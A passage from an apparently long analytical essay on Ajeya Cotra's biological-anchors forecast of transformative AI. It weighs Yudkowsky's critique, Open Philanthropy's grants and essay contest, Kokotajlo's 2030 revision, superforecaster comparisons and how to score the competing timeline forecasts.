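Reputation may have mattered more than either number. Another commenter had heard that when foundation staff interviewed academics about funding AI work, the academics dismissed MIRI as cranks, and the staff worried that associating with it would hurt their credibility. The commenter admitted this was a rumour but thought one of the foundation's write-ups supported it. As the commenter recalled, the foundation wrote that it could have given MIRI between $0.5 million and $1.5 million and chose the lower figure because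 of the signal a larger grant would send. This is the only grant in the discussion for which anyone cites the foundation's written reasons, and those reasons don't concern when AI will arrive.

### Did the foundation hold back earlier dates?

Yudkowsky also asked whether the foundation had ever put its reputation behind more urgent views before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. A commenter found an August 2022 statement on the odds of disaster, in which Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who was confident either way about an AI takeover, meaning anyone who put the odds below 10% or above 90%. Yudkowsky thought this was no more helpful on a sinking ship than the other statements he had complained about. Another commenter thought the 10% limit was helpful but the 90% limit was strange.

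On dates, the best candidate is Tom Davidson's model, which gave a median of 2043. Open Philanthropy published it about two months after ChatGPT's release, so one might suspect that the foundation held it back until early dates became respectable. Someone who did much of the engineering for the model replied that Davidson had the basic argument and a working spreadsheet by December 2021 at the latest, spent the next year adding features, checking results and responding to feedback, and had a nearly final text before ChatGPT appeared.

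The former CHAI researcher thought the cynical story implausible for another reason. The foundation's big investigations usually took more than a year and ended with a slow round of outside review. For the cynical story to be true, a large and badly run organisation would have had to take only two months to notice that opinion had shifted, change its strategy, retrieve a suppressed report, polish it and get its communications staff to approve it.

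The engineer is hardly neutral, but the claim is specific and could be checked against the spreadsheet's history. It is good evidence that staff were free to work on a model with earlier dates while Cotra's median was supposedly still the controlling estimate. It doesn't show what date the spreadsheet gave in 2021, since Davidson kept changing the model, or that anybody made a grant because of it. According to the CHAI researcher, a third report from the foundation gave a significantly later date than Cotra's. By early 2023, a reader looking for the foundation's opinion could therefore choose among three of its publications, though the one with the earliest date was not public for most of the period in dispute.

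### Did grantees copy the foundation?

A funder can also change research without changing its grants, if researchers adopt the views they think it holds. The CHAI researcher once asked someone at Open Philanthropy for an opinion and got no answer, because the foundation didn't want its grantees to fit their views to its own. The researcher found this frustrating and argued that people at CHAI were far too opinionated to adopt somebody else's beliefs without questioning them.

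Yudkowsky remembers nearly the opposite. He recalls the foundation explaining its views to MIRI and advising the institute to work from them, whereas it wouldn't tell CHAI what it thought. Both stories can be true, since they involve different people and perhaps different years. But keeping quiet in conversation can't have achieved much once the foundation's best-known forecast was online in a draft of more than 150 pages, even though Cotra said firmly that it wasn't an institutional view.

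The same researcher thought that some communities deferred heavily to the foundation, compared them with Yudkowsky's own admirers, and added that both groups underestimate how much they defer. Deference is probably the most likely way for the report to have spread a late date, but it is also the hardest to measure, because people who defer without noticing won't mention it when asked.

The foundation wanted to change minds. One commenter wondered whether its reports were meant more for convincing outside sceptics than for its own decisions. Karnofsky described both purposes in *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, an interview about the essays in which he popularised the report's conclusions. He said the essays were part of a two-year project at the foundation, whose staff felt they were making very large decisions. He also thought the foundation was held back by how few people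 saw the world as it did, and he wanted to give others something to read that would help them see that this century might be the most important one. For most readers, that view would have made AI more urgent.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher from the effective altruist circle in Oxford, told Yudkowsky under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that he had read the reports as "earnest attempts" to work something out in public, and hadn't simply agreed with them. He granted that it confused matters a bit for employees of a big funder to do this, but thought it mattered much more that somebody did the work at all. Yudkowsky agreed that the reports were earnest. He complained that it is very hard to keep one's beliefs about AI from drifting towards what pleases funders and friends, and that the foundation never treated this as a serious problem. So even the harshest critic isn't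 accusing the foundation of deliberately steering its grantees towards 2050.

His one example of people telling the foundation what it wanted to hear was the 1% chance that superforecasters supposedly gave to Olympiad gold by 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post looked up the forecasts from the 2022 tournament he seemed to mean and found the figure was at least 5%, which weakens the example.

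The tournament's forecasts of spending are more informative. The superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Cotra had publicly forecast $1 billion for 2025, so forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would have had reason to give much higher numbers. Yudkowsky suggested that they might have sensed that the foundation secretly wanted them to disagree in the sceptical direction, though in the same comment he accepted that it was now somewhat likelier that they had just been honestly wrong. The commenter replied that the opposite story was just as easy to invent, since more extreme forecasters would have made the foundation look moderate. Yudkowsky's only independent evidence for the hidden wish was the outcome of an essay contest.

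### The essay contest

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy invited essays that might change its mind about when TAI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. It received 135 entries and awarded six prizes, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. It gave a separate $75,000 to the organisers of the superforecasting tournament, whose results it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Yudkowsky says that all the money went to people arguing for later dates or lower risks, and that anyone who understood the foundation could have predicted this.

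He is roughly right about the direction. The contest's organiser acknowledged that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. By one entrant's count, only one of the six winning essays was mainly about the date. It argued that if investors expected AGI within a few decades, interest rates should already be high, and they weren't, so either the markets were badly wrong or AGI wasn't coming soon. Another winner combined people's estimates for each step towards a catastrophe and got a low overall probability, partly because its averaging method reduced the influence of the highest estimates. Commenters pointed out that the ordinary average would have been 9.7%. Marius Hobbhahn's essay on why Cotra's date was too late was also in the contest and won nothing.

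The organiser said the judges had been looking for the best challenges to the foundation's views, so it wasn't surprising that the winners were less worried than the judges. This explains why the winners disagreed with the judges, but not why they all disagreed in the same direction. The judges' probabilities for AGI by 2043, given in the contest announcement, ranged from about 10% to about 45%, so an essay arguing for 80% would also have challenged all of them.

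Those probabilities may be better evidence than the prizes, because the judges stated them before anybody was arguing about the foundation's past. None of the judges, who included foundation staff, thought AGI more likely than not by 2043, even after ChatGPT. Cotra's 2020 forecast gives roughly 30% for that year, using a straight line between her figures for 2036 and 2050, which is near the middle of the judges' range. Her forecast was for TAI, which should take at least as long to arrive as AGI, so some of the judges must have been more sceptical than she was. This fits Yudkowsky's account of what the foundation believed better than MacAskill's, but it doesn't show that the judges got their dates from her.

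The contest is weak evidence of what the foundation funded. The six prizes totalled $225,000, and the organiser didn't think the essays had changed the judges' views much. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post believed that Open Philanthropy ran the contest only because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had started it and then collapsed. The commenter also had the impression that the staff weren't excited by the entries. A proper test for bias would also compare the winning essays with the losing ones, since the judges could only reward good arguments for early AI if someone submitted them.

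Even so, some readers took the prizes as a signal of the foundation's views. One was upset that the foundation seemed to be treating AI as less urgent just when the matter was becoming critical, and asked it to state its actual views at the top of the announcement. Another worried that people would defer to the winning essays because of the foundation's status, although the judges had said they didn't endorse every conclusion. This commenter thought several of the winners were weak and listed Cotra's report among the excellent work on forecasting AI. If the judges' disclaimer couldn't stop people from reading a prize as an endorsement, Cotra's disclaimers probably didn't stop them from reading her median as the foundation's official date.

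### Careers and research agendas

A late forecast changes research only if people choose their topics by it, and the former CHAI researcher doubts that many did. In the researcher's view, technical work needs only the assumption that AI "could be soon", and arguing about the exact date polarises people and wastes time. Somebody who thinks this way would work on the same problems whether the median was 2040 or 2050. A student deciding whether to spend six years on a doctorate has more reason to care about the date. None of the commenters on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* describes making such a choice because of Cotra's median, but Yudkowsky had asked about the foundation's money and publicity, not careers.

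Kokotajlo is the only person there who says the report shaped his own work, and it didn't lead him to slow research. He replaced the settings he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. He says working with the model moved his intuitions, rather than the other way round.

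## What did the report contribute?

The best-supported contribution is Cotra's model itself, because some other forecasters used it and changed its numbers. Her defenders also credit the report with making readers expect transformative AI sooner and teaching them to forecast from computing power. Both changes happened after 2020, but it is much harder to show that the report caused them.

### Did it make readers expect TAI sooner?

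Anyone who expected TAI in the next century, or never, would have moved to an earlier date by accepting Cotra's median. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalls that a number of effective altruists had later dates than hers in 2020. In the commenter's memory, the report took a fairly strong stand against giving much probability to dates after 2100, which not everyone found obvious at the time, and so it moved people in the right direction. (Cotra did leave about 22% for TAI arriving after 2100 or never.)

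The commenter doesn't name anybody who changed their mind. The few first-hand accounts differ, and the most important one describes a shift towards later dates. A reader of Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky asked what the forecast was supposed to achieve. Someone, evidently Karnofsky himself, answered that it was a tool for making debates about timelines more concrete. He added that Cotra's work had "lengthened my own timelines" by showing him that some arguments from biology for an early date were weaker than he had thought, but he guessed that it had shortened other people's.

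The report seems to have led Karnofsky, the reader whose opinion mattered most for funding, to expect TAI later, which is the effect critics complain about. This is surprising, since his median was later than Cotra's. The shift was probably small, because by his own account his views had stayed broadly the same for several years.

Another account comes from an EA Forum commenter who had long hesitated to adopt views as worrying as Karnofsky's and Cotra's. The commenter ended up with a median of about 2050 and a 20% chance by 2036, very close to Cotra's forecast, but credits the change to a breakthrough on a mathematics benchmark. Cotra's numbers may still have made the new position easier to accept.

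Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier because of the report, but he changed its inputs rather than accepting its median estimate.

It is also hard to show that the report made TAI this century a respectable subject. The former CHAI researcher who defended Open Philanthropy in the comments on Yudkowsky's post says that timelines were "an incredibly cursed topic" from 2016 to 2020, and that hardly any argument about them had much connection to reality. The researcher thinks the foundation did well to act on the weak arguments it had, but adds that Cotra's weren't the only ones. Yudkowsky doubts that the foundation made people take the danger any more seriously, and to him it looks as if "the only thing that broke the logjam was ChatGPT".

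Some people were already treating AGI as a practical matter before ChatGPT. In June 2021, a LessWrong user linked to Cotra's post on the site and asked for standard advice on how to prepare financially for AGI. But LessWrong's readers had been discussing AGI for years and didn't need a foundation's backing to take it seriously. Better evidence of influence would be an economist, official or machine learning researcher who had dismissed the idea and changed their mind after reading the report, and Cotra's defenders haven't pointed to one.

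One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* credits Cotra with holding back forecasts that may turn out to be far too early. The examples are Anthropic's public expectation of a "country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027, the essay series *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, and *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in 2025. The commenter sees only about a 55% chance that by 2037 an AI will be able to kill everyone and run the economy by itself.

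The report's median of 2050 could have pulled both people who expected transformative AI much later and people who expected it much sooner towards that date. Whether this helped those who expected it sooner depends on how close 2050 turns out to be to the actual date.

### Did it make compute central?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits Cotra with getting the scaling hypothesis right, the idea that AI improves mainly because developers use more computation. She also identified four things a forecaster would need to measure: the compute used in the largest training runs, the price of compute, how much developers will spend, and how quickly algorithms reduce the compute required. Epoch AI now publishes estimates of all four.

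Epoch's founders were interested in Cotra's question. In the EA Forum version of *Announcing Epoch*, they said their purpose was to support AI strategy and improve forecasts of transformative AI, which they defined much as Open Philanthropy did. Cotra's model was also one of the first two forecasting models they explained in detail.

But they had begun collecting data before that. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*, they first published a paper on the training compute of more than 100 models, which *The Economist* and the OECD picked up, and later published the guide to Cotra's report. *What is Epoch?* also says the organisation began as an effort to collect and organise data on AI models. Neither account gives the report as the reason for starting. The founders knew the report well and may have been influenced by it anyway, but the documents are equally consistent with their having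 already been interested in measuring compute and then finding in Cotra's model a good use for their data.

Others had measured compute growth and algorithmic progress before Cotra. In 2018, OpenAI published an analysis of how fast the compute used in the largest training runs was growing, and Cotra took her main figure for algorithmic progress from Hernandez and Brown's measurements. She made such figures more important, because anyone who accepted her model could see that a different rate of algorithmic progress would change the forecast date. By the time Filan interviewed Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, for AXRP's *37* (2024), the main topics in their discussion of AI's future were compute, algorithms, data and whether continued scaling could produce AGI.

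The scaling-law papers and GPT-3 would probably have made compute central even without Cotra's report. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that language models improve predictably as developers add computation, data and parameters, and GPT-3 followed a few months later. Both came out before Cotra posted her report and gave companies a direct reason to buy more chips.

A scaling law predicts how well a model of a given size will guess the next word, but not how good those guesses must be before the model can do a scientist's job, so it doesn't give a date for TAI. Cotra used biology to estimate how much compute TAI would take. Without her report, people would still have watched compute grow, but with less idea of what amount to watch for.

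The follow-up posts suggest that other people found this useful. Besides the one about finances, the posts that link to Cotra's include a comparison of how bees and machine learning systems learn (March 2021), a discussion of the lifetime anchor (September 2021), and a forecast of progress in language models (October 2021). A link can be a courtesy, but few forecasters would have written about bees or the lifetime anchor without some interest in comparing brains with computers.

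Alexander also says that Cotra introduced concepts such as "time horizons" that are now in common use. This is only partly right, because METR's time horizon is a different quantity from Cotra's horizon length. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the two may be connected, because the length of task a model can do probably matches the length of the tasks it trained on, and training on tasks ten times as long takes at least ten times as much compute. If he is right, METR's figures are evidence about the most uncertain term in Cotra's formula. But he called this a conjecture that he couldn't check, since he no longer works at an AI company.

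### Compute as a point of control

Lennart Heim, who later co-founded Epoch AI, wrote a series of posts called *Transformative AI and Compute* in September 2021. The series' summary and first part both link to Cotra's report. Heim later treated compute as something governments could use to control AI development, an approach now known as compute governance.

Kokotajlo explained the appeal in his 80,000 Hours interview. He had run many exercises in which people played the US and Chinese governments, AI companies and the AIs. The players often wanted an agreement to slow down, but each side feared that the other would keep a secret data centre running. If inspectors could account for the great majority of the world's advanced chips, whatever remained hidden would be too small to pose much threat. He thought it would be relatively easy to learn where chips are and whether they are switched on.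 Telling whether they are training a new model or only running an old one needs more research.

This plan assumes that powerful AI requires a great deal of compute and that chips are easier to track than algorithms. Cotra's report supports the first assumption, since most of her anchors implied far more compute than anyone could afford in 2020. The second holds because chips are physical objects, so it doesn't depend on the report's comparison of computers with brains.

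Cotra's main error would also have misled anyone who used her numbers to design such controls. Suppose a government caps the size of training runs. If algorithms improve 1.3x a year, as she assumed, a developer could get the same result with a tenth of the compute after nearly nine years. At 3.0x a year, that would take about two years. So a cap that looks safe for a decade under her assumption might need replacing after two or three years.

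The report therefore has a documented link to early writing on compute governance, but that link doesn't show how much Heim needed the report. He could have started from the scaling laws, and his later arguments don't depend on a median forecast of 2050.

### How Kokotajlo got 2030 from the same model

Kokotajlo praised the report more highly than anyone else, calling it "the best thing that's ever been written about AI timelines". In his view, most other ways of forecasting AI were like predicting the climate by extending a line of past temperatures, listing things that might make the world warmer or colder, or polling people with vaguely relevant qualifications. Cotra's framework was like an actual climate model. (Karnofsky had used the same comparison to make the opposite point.)

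Kokotajlo thought the framework assumes less than people realized. Some objected that AI would run short of data before compute. He answered that they could still use the model by putting most of the probability on very large compute requirements and replacing Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress with the rate at which they expected data collection to improve. For the same reason, he wanted forecasters to start from her model and add whatever they thought was missing, rather than average her date with dates from other methods.

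He wanted to change three things. He thought TAI would take much less compute than Cotra's estimates implied, he worried that the requirement would fall faster than she projected, and he wanted to forecast the "point of no return" instead of TAI. After that point, which might come well before TAI, people can no longer do much to prevent a disaster.

He turned the first disagreement into a thought experiment in a 2021 post, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude). He asked what people could build with 2020's algorithms and ideas if they had a trillion times more compute, and how likely it was that some of it would be transformative. A trillion times GPT-3's training compute is about 10³⁵ FLOP, close to the middle of Cotra's range, so her answer would be roughly 50%. Anyone who thinks the chance is much higher should expect TAI sooner than she did.

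Kokotajlo didn't mention brains in his question. Readers can answer it by imagining the particular systems he described in the post and asking what they could do. He later explained that he expected such systems to be transformative because of the way existing ones had improved with scale, not because a trillion is an impressive number.

Kokotajlo got a median of about 2030 when he put his own values in Cotra's spreadsheet. The table uses illustrative settings, not his, to show what it takes to reach that date while keeping Cotra's forecasts of budgets and chip prices. Under those forecasts, a developer could afford about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2030.

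| Algorithmic progress | Total gain, 2020 to 2030 | Median requirement that gives 2030 | Compared with Cotra's medium-horizon anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every two years | 32x | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 100,000 times lower |
| Requirement halves every year | 1,000x | 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 3,000 times lower |
| 3.0x a year | 59,000x | 5 × 10³² FLOP | 60 times lower |

To get a forecast of 2030 by changing only the compute requirement, someone has to lower it by five orders of magnitude, to a little above the lifetime anchor. With the faster algorithmic progress that Epoch AI later measured, a much smaller reduction is enough. Kokotajlo suspected that the report set the requirement too high and assumed algorithmic progress that was too slow, so he could reach 2030 without an extreme view of either.

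### Who gets the credit for the later forecasts?

In the 2025 thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a commenter remembered a 2022 talk in which Kokotajlo argued for AGI within ten years and said, "I stand on the shoulders of Ajeya Cotra". Kokotajlo confirmed that he thinks of it that way. Another commenter found this bizarre and told him that his models obviously didn't build on hers and that he was crediting the wrong work. Yudkowsky couldn't imagine how anyone could build anything sound on Cotra's work, and said he would probably also consider an argument for early dates invalid if it relied on that work.

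*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* makes the sceptical case in more detail. It points out that Kokotajlo improved the model mainly by replacing the biological anchors with his own estimates of the compute required. It argues that estimating this requirement is the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

This is a fair description of what Kokotajlo replaced, but he kept the rest of Cotra's structure. Her error in estimating algorithmic progress shows that the compute requirement wasn't the only part that was hard to estimate.

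Her influence on *AI 2027* is less clear. One commenter in the thread noted that its forecast of available compute followed a similar procedure to hers. But Kokotajlo didn't mention Cotra or brains when he discussed the scenario at length with 80,000 Hours. He relied most on METR's finding that the length of coding tasks AI can complete was doubling about every six months. Extending that trend, he expected AI to be able to speed up AI research considerably by around 2030.

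He still reasoned like someone who had used Cotra's model. He called training compute the most important input to AI progress and expected its growth to slow within a few years as companies ran out of money, but he thought growth might speed up if AI began to automate research first. He gave even odds on which would happen first. His median forecast for AGI at the time was 2029.

Kokotajlo's own testimony is good evidence that Cotra's model shaped his thinking before 2022. But *AI 2027* relies on a measurement that didn't exist until 2025, and a forecaster who had never heard of Cotra could have extrapolated the same trend. If she deserves credit for the scenario, it is mostly for influencing Kokotajlo, who wrote it.

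### If the model can give any date, what use is it?

Yudkowsky had a more basic objection. He asked Kokotajlo why, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050 equally well, forecasters don't admit that they start with an intuition and then look for parameters to match it. Kokotajlo replied that in his case it was mostly the other way round, although he found it hard to be sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said that intuitions are still central to his own forecasts. He uses a model to express, refine and sometimes change those intuitions.

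The record partly supports Yudkowsky. The model gave about 2030 with Kokotajlo's values and about 2065 with Alexander's. Both were well informed and trying to be accurate, so they clearly couldn't learn when to expect TAI from the model alone. As Kokotajlo points out, the model assumes very little, but that is also a weakness here, because it can fit every opinion and so does little to correct mistaken ones.

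A defender in the thread compared the model with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying quantities such as how many stars have planets. Drake's original values gave between 1,000 and 100 million civilisations, but astronomers have found none besides ours. The defender saw nothing wrong with the equation itself, and thought that if Cotra's structure was also right, the natural response was to correct her values. The comparison is also a reason to doubt her model, because people have had the Drake equation for decades and still don't know how many civilisations there are.

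By contrast, some of Cotra's inputs can be measured within a few years, such as her assumptions about algorithms, which the same defender copied into the thread. She gave each anchor its own rate of progress and a limit on how far algorithms could reduce the requirement by 2100. The last column shows when algorithms would reach that limit if they improved 3.0x a year from 2020.

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Largest total reduction by 2100 | Limit reached at 3.0x a year |
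|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100x | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100x | 2024 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000x | 2026 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000x | 2026 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000x | 2028 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000x | 2030 |

If Epoch AI's estimate is right, algorithms have already improved by more than Cotra allowed for the whole century under four of her six anchors. Nobody could find such a mistake in a forecast that gave only a date. Because Cotra wrote down her numbers, Crox could check the model's inputs one by one, as he did with Davidson's revision, and see which were wrong and by how much.

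Readers in 2020 could change any number in the model, but they had little evidence about which one to change. The model was therefore much more useful for learning from the error once the measurements existed than for avoiding it.

### Was it worth publishing, even if it was wrong?

Cotton-Barratt argued that it was valuable for somebody to work through the question in public, a defence that doesn't depend on the date being right. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* similarly thought that work can be a productive step in a conversation even if it turns out to be wrong or its method is hard to defend.

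The report's detail can help critics as well as supporters, as the former CHAI researcher's response shows. The researcher considers compute-based forecasts a flawed way to predict timelines but better than the alternatives, and relies on them more than on anything except METR's work. But the researcher also found a weak point in the report, its assumption that engineered things fall short of natural ones by about the same factor in every field. The support for this assumption was an eight-page document. To trust it, the researcher would want a clear rule for choosing what to compare, more examples, and a check on whether the gap was the same in 1950 or 2000. A theory of why evolution and human engineers should differ by a steady amount would also help.

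Nobody seems to have done all this work. The researcher didn't blame Open Philanthropy, because few people could do the work and their time was better spent on Davidson's model. Still, readers who know that a large forecast depends partly on eight pages can decide how far to trust it.

Yudkowsky thinks detail has the opposite effect on most readers. In his 2021 dialogue, he warned that a huge, careful report full of alternative calculations would probably make people give it more authority, however many uncertainties it listed. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* makes the same point with an old story about a retired engineer who fixes a machine by making one chalk mark, then charges $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. The commenter argues that any bureaucracy can commission 169 pages of graphs and equations, which is the $5 part, and that the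 $495 part is reaching the right conclusion.

The story is a good warning against judging a forecast by its length. It is less helpful for deciding in advance which engineer to trust, since a reader can't inspect tacit knowledge. In the 2025 thread, the commenter who credited Cotra with restraining early forecasts made a related complaint about Yudkowsky, who bet at even odds in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030, though he said the bet wasn't very serious, and joked in 2022 about whether newborn children would live to see kindergarten. The commenter thought the bet and the joke implied a median of about 2028 to 2030, and that people shouldn't get more credit for joking predictions than for a hundred-page report. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of things that are wrong.

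Cotra could have put her admission about algorithmic progress beside the 2050 date, where people who read only the summaries might have seen it. Yudkowsky wanted her to label the report obviously wrong, but she couldn't honestly have done that because she believed the method was sound enough to inform a forecast.

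## Compared with what was the report helpful or harmful?

Whether the report helped depends on what people would otherwise have believed. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky concedes this about his passenger in the expensive suit. Someone who expected TAI in 2090 would move their forecast forty years earlier by adopting a median of 2050, while someone who expected it in 2034 would move theirs sixteen years later. Critics and defenders mostly don't say which of these people they have in mind. They also have different ideas of what Open Philanthropy could have published instead.

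### If readers had kept the outside world's views

Machine learning researchers mostly expected human-level AI later than Cotra did. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two of the field's main conferences. The 352 who answered gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years, or by about 2061. The figure for automating all human jobs was 120 years, although a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job. The researchers' estimate was therefore about ten years later than Cotra's on the first question and more than eighty years later on the second.

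AI researchers' views had hardly changed by the time Cotra was writing. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Baobao Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a second survey, from late 2019, in which researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Those who hadn't taken part in 2016 gave much the same answers as those who had. A reader who trusted the field just before the report came out would therefore have moved their estimate only about eight years earlier by accepting Cotra's 2052. But a smaller survey from 2014 had a median of 2040, and a reader who relied on that one would have moved their estimate later.

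The superforecasters' 2022 forecasts were much further from Cotra's. They expected spending to grow slowly and the price of computation to fall slowly, and with their inputs her model gives a median of about 2090 instead of 2050.

The forecasts of training costs are the easiest to check, because developers have since spent the money. Cotra's spreadsheet puts the most expensive training run up to 2025 at $1 billion. In the summer of 2022, the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million, and the typical superforecaster saw only a 5% chance of costs above $70 million. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained that year, cost about $50 million, so costs had probably passed the superforecasters' 2024 figure two years early. When *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* appeared, it was still unclear whether Cotra's forecast would be any closer, since $1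 billion was far above every estimate of actual costs. She had also become less confident that there would be a billion-dollar run by 2025.

Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* settled on $178 million for the earliest year it covered. If that is about right for 2024, the superforecasters' estimate was too low by a factor of five. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.5x a year, the cost would reach about $445 million in 2025, which would make Cotra's estimate too high by a little over a factor of two. She may have been closer, because she also counted runs that companies don't disclose, which public estimates can miss.

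The superforecasters pointed out that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years, and they thought that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growing size of models. Some expected developers to run short of data first. The AI experts in the tournament began with much higher forecasts of training costs and lowered them after discussing the question with the superforecasters. The experts moved in the wrong direction after listening to respected forecasters with later dates, and critics say the report had the same effect on its readers.

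The tournament's organisers have since checked its short-term questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts had given them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which is between the 1% that Yudkowsky remembered and the 5% that a commenter worked out. They were too optimistic about the price of green hydrogen and the growth of carbon capture, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. On the full set of questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. Much of Cotra's model extends trends too, which may partly explain why it did better on spending.

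Compared with these views, the report helped, though only mildly for someone who trusted machine learning researchers. This comparison is fair only for readers who held such views, and Cotra's defenders have found hardly any who changed their minds because of the report.

### If readers had kept the earlier dates around them

The critics' case is strongest when they compare the report with what some well-informed people already thought. The eight medians from Ord's 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of the list is 2034, and removing any one of the eight doesn't change that. Ord's own median was 2034. He thinks these dates have held up well, and they are much closer than Cotra's to what most people in the discussion now expect.

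Yudkowsky had named MacAskill as an example of "Oxford EA" (effective altruism). MacAskill replied in the EA Forum thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that his views on timelines had been wrong then, but that nobody should take them as typical of Oxford. He suggested Ord as a better example. He also had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the report did, which would mean his views were not typical of the foundation either.

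Someone with a median of 2034 who adopted Cotra's forecast would have lowered their probability of transformative AI by 2036 from over 50% to about 15%. That drop is enough to reverse the choice between fast and slow work in the earlier example. It would be a serious harm, much larger than the benefit to a machine learning researcher whose median moved from 2060 to 2052.

But Ord asked about AGI, which could arrive some years before TAI. He also ran the exercise in 2017, which MacAskill remembers as the year of a "Great AI Timelines Scare", when a couple of leading safety researchers argued that AGI might be five years away and DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero had unsettled people. MacAskill thinks the researchers were right about the importance of scaling but much too early with their date. Even at Yudkowsky's institute, researchers disagreed that year, and their combined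 estimate gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035. Some of the eight may have moved back to later dates by 2020 without Cotra's influence.

It also matters who would have deferred to Cotra. People who had thought about the question enough to plot their own probabilities were probably the least likely to replace them with her median. Readers further from the discussion were more at risk, but many of them couldn't have kept the earlier dates in mind because they had never heard them. Some of the people who held those views kept quiet. This comparison applies to these readers only if the report discouraged insiders from speaking up, or made them sound less credible when they did. Yudkowsky believes that something like this happened, but nobody in either thread describes a case.

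### If Open Philanthropy had said "I don't know"

Yudkowsky would have preferred the foundation to say "I don't know". He doesn't say that it should have published an earlier date. By his own summary, he told Cotra in 2021 that neither of them knew when AGI would come, that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her dates were too late.

A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* didn't accept that Eliezer Yudkowsky had merely professed ignorance, and inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 from his 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan and a joke he tweeted in December 2022. The later date comes from the bet. The joke was that parents conceiving that day "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten. Such a child would start in about September 2028, so if a fair chance means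 50%, the median is late 2028.

Neither is a proper forecast. Yudkowsky wrote the tweet to temper excitement about ChatGPT, and guessed that AGI would take "surprisingly long from here". He also says he has told people for years to stop trading timelines as if they were star signs. Still, he wrote in his 2021 essay that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050, so the commenter is right that he had a view about the date.

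The commenter compared Cotra's and Yudkowsky's forecasts on the same event, the arrival of an AI that could kill all humans if it wanted to and then run the economy by itself. The commenter guessed that Cotra in 2020 would have expected this in about 2056, a few years after TAI. The commenter proposed counting Yudkowsky's forecast as better if such an AI arrives before 2037 and Cotra's as better if it arrives later, and considered Yudkowsky very slightly ahead because the chance of arrival by 2037 was put at 55%.

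The arithmetic midpoint between 2056 and Yudkowsky's 2028 to 2030 is 2042 or 2043, so the commenter's cut-off is five or six years earlier. The commenter doesn't explain it, but one gets nearly the same year by comparing how long each of them expected to wait, as a ratio. Counting from 2020, Yudkowsky expected to wait 8 to 10 years and Cotra 36. The wait at which both are wrong by the same factor is the geometric mean:

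√(8 × 36) ≈ 17 years, or 2037

√(10 × 36) ≈ 19 years, or 2039

If the AI arrives in 2037, Yudkowsky's forecast of eight years was too short by a factor of 2.1, and Cotra's forecast of 36 years was too long by the same factor. Ratios suit this question because a five-year error is large for something ten years away and small for something fifty years away. But if the AI arrives between about 2037 and 2042, Cotra's forecast is closer by ratio even though Yudkowsky's is off by fewer years.

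Medians are a crude way to score forecasts. In another argument with Yudkowsky, a friend of Cotra's guessed that she would have given about 10% to AGI arriving between 2025 and 2036, and that people with earlier dates might have given 40%. If AGI does arrive in those years, they will have done four times as well as she did. The friend didn't think this was a massive difference, but it could be to a funder, because 10% and 40% can justify quite different budgets.

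A funder who says "I don't know" needs such a probability too, and the words don't supply one. Somebody who thinks AGI is equally likely in each of the hundred years after 2020 gives it a 16% chance by 2036, almost exactly Cotra's figure for TAI, with a median of 2070. Somebody else might be unsure even of the scale, and think a wait of one to ten years as likely as one of ten to a hundred. If that person spreads their belief evenly over the logarithm of the wait, the chance by 2036 is:

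log₁₀(16) / log₁₀(100) ≈ 60%

The median is then 2030. Both people could honestly say that they don't know.

If Open Philanthropy had professed ignorance instead of publishing the report, its own plans would probably have changed little, because Karnofsky was already working with at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Outside readers, however, would not have had a respectable-looking date to rely on. If they relied on it heavily, the report was somewhat harmful compared with professing ignorance.

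### If the same report had used better numbers

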